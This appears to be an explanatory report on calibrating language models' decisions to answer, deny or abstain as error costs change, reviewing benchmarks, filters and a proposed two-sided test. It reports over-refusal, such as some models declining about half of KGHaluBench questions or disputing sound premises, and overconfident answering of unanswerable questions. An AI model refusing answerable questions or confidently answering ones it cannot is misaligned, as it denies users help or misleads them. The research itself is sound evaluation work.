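To follow thresholds set by cost, an assistant has to adjust how often it affirms, denies and abstains by about the right amount when the costs change. When the penalty for errors rises, recent models usually adjust in the right direction, but not by enough. Filters outside the model often do better, as long as the new questions resemble the ones developers used to set the filter.

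### Penalties stated in the question

Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA with an open rubric, which states the scoring rule with each question. The rules were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores zero. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

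The next table shows what the models did without a stated rule, inferred from the published scores, and how they scored at a penalty of 1.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| **GPT-5** | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
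| **Grok 4** | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and having the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed helped further. Without a stated rule, this consistency check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the check.

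A simple instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions when it had no rule, and on 1.5% when the rule gave credit only for correct answers. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was correct, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Choosing the few answers that are at least 90% likely to be correct is harder.

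### Prices for 15,000 mistakes

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for a mistake on each question. Half of its 15,000 questions have answers and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline, for example because they omit necessary information or rest on a false premise.

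To set the penalty for a wrong answer to each question, AI judges compared four questions at a time. They picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm if an ordinary adult relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a single scale. The researchers set the median penalty at 2, twice the value of a correct answer, and the rest ranged from 0.07 to about 105.

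As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students compared 1,500 of the questions in the same way. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the AI judges' ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. This agreement supports the order of the prices but not their size, because the researchers chose the median.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L and a needless refusal loses C. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, and refusing an answerable question scores −C. The model should therefore answer when:

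p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

With L = 9 and C = 2, the threshold is 70%. If needless refusals carried no penalty (C = 0), it would be 90%. This threshold is the earlier affirm threshold in different notation, because a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less than a correct one and a needless refusal scores 1 + C points less.

Lei and colleagues used C = 2 for their main results, which makes the rule quite permissive. When L is 2 or less, as it is for about half of the questions, a model should answer any answerable question, however unsure it is. On a yes-or-no question, where the better guess has at least a 50% chance of being right, a model should refuse only if L is above 5. These penalties also conflict with OpenAI's published ranking, which always ranks declining to answer above answering wrongly.

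The performance ranking of the 20 models barely changed for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially from 16 upwards.

### Better answers and poorer refusals

UtilityBench's overall score runs from 0 for the worst possible replies to 1 for the best. The results below are for models using little or no extended reasoning.

| | Right on answerable questions | Declined when it should | Overall score |
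|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| **GPT-5** | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of the 20 models but came 14th overall. It answered 67% of the questions, although it should have refused half of them. Answering this often helped it in subjects where mistakes were minor and hurt it where they were serious.

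Extended reasoning had a similar effect. It made the models better at finding answers, but apparently also more inclined to give one when none existed. With reasoning on, MiMo V2.5 correctly answered about 990 more of the 7,500 answerable questions, but it also answered about 1,830 more of the 7,500 it should have declined, and its overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna also solved more and declined less, but its score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.732.

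Lei and colleagues then compared two instructions on four models. One was a plain hint to answer only if the information was sufficient and the model was confident, and otherwise to reply "I cannot answer". It raised all four scores, by 0.07 to 0.13. The other instruction, to assess the consequences of a mistake before deciding, raised the scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo V2.5 by 0.14 and 0.10, but those of GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus by about 0.01 or less.

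The researchers attribute this to models' difficulty judging the consequences of a question in isolation. The AI judges that set L and C had an easier task because they always compared four questions. Being told to be helpful when the consequences were low may also have encouraged models to answer trivial questions that had no answer. Neither instruction stated L or C, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models would have followed these values if they had known them.

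### Hallucination and abstention rates

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses the same order as OpenAI's ranking in its AA-Omniscience Index. The index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, with results running from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right.

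When the index launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the good results of Anthropic's models to low hallucination rates instead.

By the time of GPT-5.5, the highest accuracy had reached 57%. On the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro with 25%. These rates imply that the models abstained on roughly 83% and 75% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' index scores, so these figures aren't directly comparable with current results.

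A model that knows very little can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining on nearly everything. On another Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A weakness of the index is that models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model with 40% right, 15% wrong and 45% abstentions scores 25, and so does one with 57% right, 32% wrong and 11% abstentions.

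Some models abstain too much. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a structured database of facts, found that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. Abstaining can still help when a model knows little. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B knew the same number of things in the test, but Llama was wrong about 30% of them and Gemma was wrong about 59%. Nearly all of the difference came from Llama's abstentions.

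### Confidence scores and filters

A developer who doesn't trust a model to apply a threshold can add a
separate step that estimates the probability that the model's draft answer is right and shows the answer only if the estimate is high enough. The estimate can come from the confidence the model states, the probabilities it assigns to the words in its answer, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. In UtilityBench, using stated confidence improved the overall score in every comparison, while using repeated answers made little difference or lowered it.

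That score depends only on how well a model ranks its answers. Using a threshold also requires accurate probabilities, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues found with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They tested three filters on 2,000 trivia questions and averaged their results over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
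|---|---|---|
| **Model's own probability, uncorrected** | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| **The same probability, calibrated** | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| **Separately trained filter, calibrated** | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Calibration used 500 questions with known answers to convert the model's overconfident scores into realistic probabilities, without changing the order of the scores. Training on 8,000 of the model's earlier answers, each marked right or wrong, enabled the filter to reorder the scores, so it allowed more answers with fewer mistakes.

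The filter did much worse when Terven and colleagues applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At the 85% threshold, no more than 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but about 34% were. Its average score over both thresholds was below zero, the score for always abstaining. The automatic grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. Partial corrections brought the score closer to zero but did not show that it was positive.

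### Training on stated thresholds

Terven and colleagues also trained the model, rewarding it according to a threshold stated in each prompt. Before training, it answered 79% of the trivia questions. After the most varied version of the training, it answered 28%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 43% to 22%. But raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only 2 percentage points. A comparison model whose rewards ignored the stated threshold changed just as much. The training made the model more cautious in general but didn't teach it to adjust its caution to the stated threshold.

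Part of the problem may be how such training works. It compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the better ones. A higher threshold lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount, so if all the replies are answers, the comparison between them doesn't change. The model can learn what the threshold means only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes declines.

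Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found the same rigidity in TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. The trained models' answer rates barely changed even when the researchers retrained them with different rewards for abstaining. The models were also no better than a good external filter at choosing when to abstain. About 84% of the questions they declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The trained models made fewer errors mainly because training had improved their answers.

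Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to be accurate and used a filter for abstention. Their approach had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average when both answered the same share of questions, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Developers can also adjust the filter's threshold, so they could use the same model with a strict filter for drug questions and a looser filter for reading lists.

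### What a guaranteed error rate assumes

Conformal methods set a filter's cut-off so that the error rate is very likely to stay below a limit. A developer collects questions with known answers, counts the errors above each possible cut-off, and adds a margin in case the sample has unusually few errors. The developer then picks the cut-off that allows the most answers while staying within the limit.

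With the simplest formula that Kotte tested and a 90% guarantee, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 answers. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% therefore requires that no more than 6.1% of those answers be wrong. With 100 answers, the margin is 12.2 points, so that error rate can't be guaranteed even if every answer is correct.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions are a random sample of the questions users will ask. When Kotte moved cut-offs from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusted the cut-off after each answer also failed, although it worked when the questions changed gradually. A third method correctly gave no guarantee in all 16 cases, but it required the right answer to every question. Assistants rarely get that information, especially about false denials.

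Most of these methods limit all errors together. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) instead limits the share of "no" decisions that are false denials. It studies tasks such as detecting harmful messages and discarding irrelevant documents, using probabilities from decision models such as Jev. If those probabilities were accurate, saying "no" only when the probability of "yes" is below 10% would keep the share of wrong "no" decisions below 10%. In practice, the share exceeded the limit in about half of the tests when cut-offs were chosen this way, compared with 7.8% for Learn Then Test, which checks cut-offs against known answers.

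The probabilities were unreliable partly because calibration varied with the task. Jev's average gap between probability and outcome was 3.4 percentage points on one set of messages and 29 on a set of scientific documents.

A developer could use this method to check an assistant's denials, with three cautions:

- **Sample size:** Guaranteeing that fewer than 1% of denials are false, with 90% confidence, takes at least 230 denials without a single mistake.
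- **Averages:** The guarantee covers denials as a group. If 900 things each have a 0.1% chance of existing and another 100 each have a 9.1% chance, denying all of them gives an average error rate of 1%. An assistant with a 1% deny threshold should abstain on those 100.
- **Base rates:** A larger share of denials are false when more of the things exist, so a guarantee set on questions with a low base rate may fail on questions with a higher one.

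### Which tests separate the two errors

None of the main benchmarks charges separately for false denials and false affirmations.

| Test | Penalty for errors | Does it separate false denials? |
|---|---|---|
| **Kalai and colleagues, open rubrics** | One stated penalty | No |
| **Lei and colleagues, UtilityBench** | One price per question | No |
| ***AA-Omniscience*** | One point | No |
| **Jung and Gonen, PhantomBench** | None, only a hallucination rate | No, it counts denials as abstentions |
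| **Messoudi and Mansar** | A limit on wrong "no" decisions | Yes, but without a limit on wrong "yes" decisions |

UtilityBench can score a false denial as a refusal instead of a wrong answer, because it counts a reply that corrects a false premise as a refusal. ChatGPT's "That didn't happen" about the capture of Maduro might therefore have lost the 2 points for a needless refusal, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer.

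*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) comes closest to testing for both false affirmations and false denials. It used real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. A model can make a false affirmation by accepting a false premise, or a false denial by disputing a true one. For example, one model wrongly disputed that the ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic.

With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly disputed none of the 120 false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it disputed 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the 120 sound ones. Given the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance, disputing 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models dispute premises more often without making them much better at telling false premises from sound ones.

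Wagner then gave the instruction only when a classifier detected signs of a problem with the question in the model's internal activity. Llama disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. About a quarter of the questions in the full collection have false premises. At that rate, and counting only these two errors, the selective approach is better than never disputing a premise if a false affirmation is worse than a false denial. Letting the model decide when to dispute a premise is the best of the three approaches only if a false affirmation is more than about four times as bad as a false denial.

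Ordinary confidence scores were almost useless for detecting false premises, because the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as other questions. Wagner therefore proposes two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right, with a separate limit on each kind of error. The results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may judge premises better.

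### A test with separate penalties

A two-sided test could use 1,000 real items and 1,000 invented ones, matched by type and style. Each obscure court case would have an invented counterpart with an equally plausible name, court and year. For drug interactions, the invented items would use drug pairs that editors have reviewed and cleared, not pairs that are merely missing from a database. At least half of the real items should be rare, because models confuse rare items with invented ones most often.

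The researchers would need to check that an item's wording alone doesn't reveal whether the name in it is real or invented. Wagner found that a simple program could separate most of the unanswerable questions in one popular test from the answerable ones using only their words. If a program like that can separate the real names from the invented ones, the researchers should rewrite the items. Experts should also search for each invented item, because if a real one were mislabelled as invented, a correct "yes" would be counted as a false affirmation.

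Each question would include the share of items that are real and the costs of a false affirmation (A), a false denial (D) and an abstention (c). Graders would sort the replies into yes, no and no verdict, counting "I found nothing" as no verdict and "probably not" as no. The model would be asked about every item in three separate conversations, each with a different set of costs.

| A | D | c | Deny below | Affirm above | Correct response to the change |
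|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% | Starting point |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 90% | Fewer denials, same affirmations |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 99% | Fewer affirmations, same denials |

A model that just becomes more cautious overall would make fewer denials and fewer affirmations in the second and third rows. A test with only one penalty can't detect that mistake.

It also can't distinguish the two imaginary models below, which have the same numbers of correct answers, errors and abstentions.

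| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| **False denials** | 100 | 50 |
| **False affirmations** | 50 | 100 |
| **Abstentions** | 450 | 450 |
| **Cost per question, A = D = 10** | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Cost per question, D = 100** | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| **Cost per question, A = 100** | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Always abstaining would cost 1 per question, so both models are barely worth using when each type of error costs 10. If D rises to 100 and the models keep answering the same way, both are much worse than always abstaining. Model X could cut its cost to about 0.88 per question by abstaining whenever it would have said "no", even though 700 of its 800 denials are correct.

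A poor result could mean that the model has bad estimates or that it ignores the thresholds. To find out which, the researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation for the probability that each item is real, then apply the thresholds to those numbers themselves. If the resulting decisions score much better than the model's own, the model had useful estimates but didn't act on them.

The test should also vary the share of real items. In the example, 12.5% of Model X's denials are false when half of the items are real. If only 5% were real and Model X behaved the same way, about 0.7% of its denials would be false, which is low enough to meet a 1% threshold for denying. A model that follows the thresholds should therefore deny more readily when told in the question that most of the items are invented.

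The test would be closer to ordinary use if some questions took an item's existence for granted and others asked for a complete list, so that graders could count implied denials. The researchers should also set any filter on one subject, such as case law, and test it on another, such as drug interactions, before relying on it for new kinds of question.
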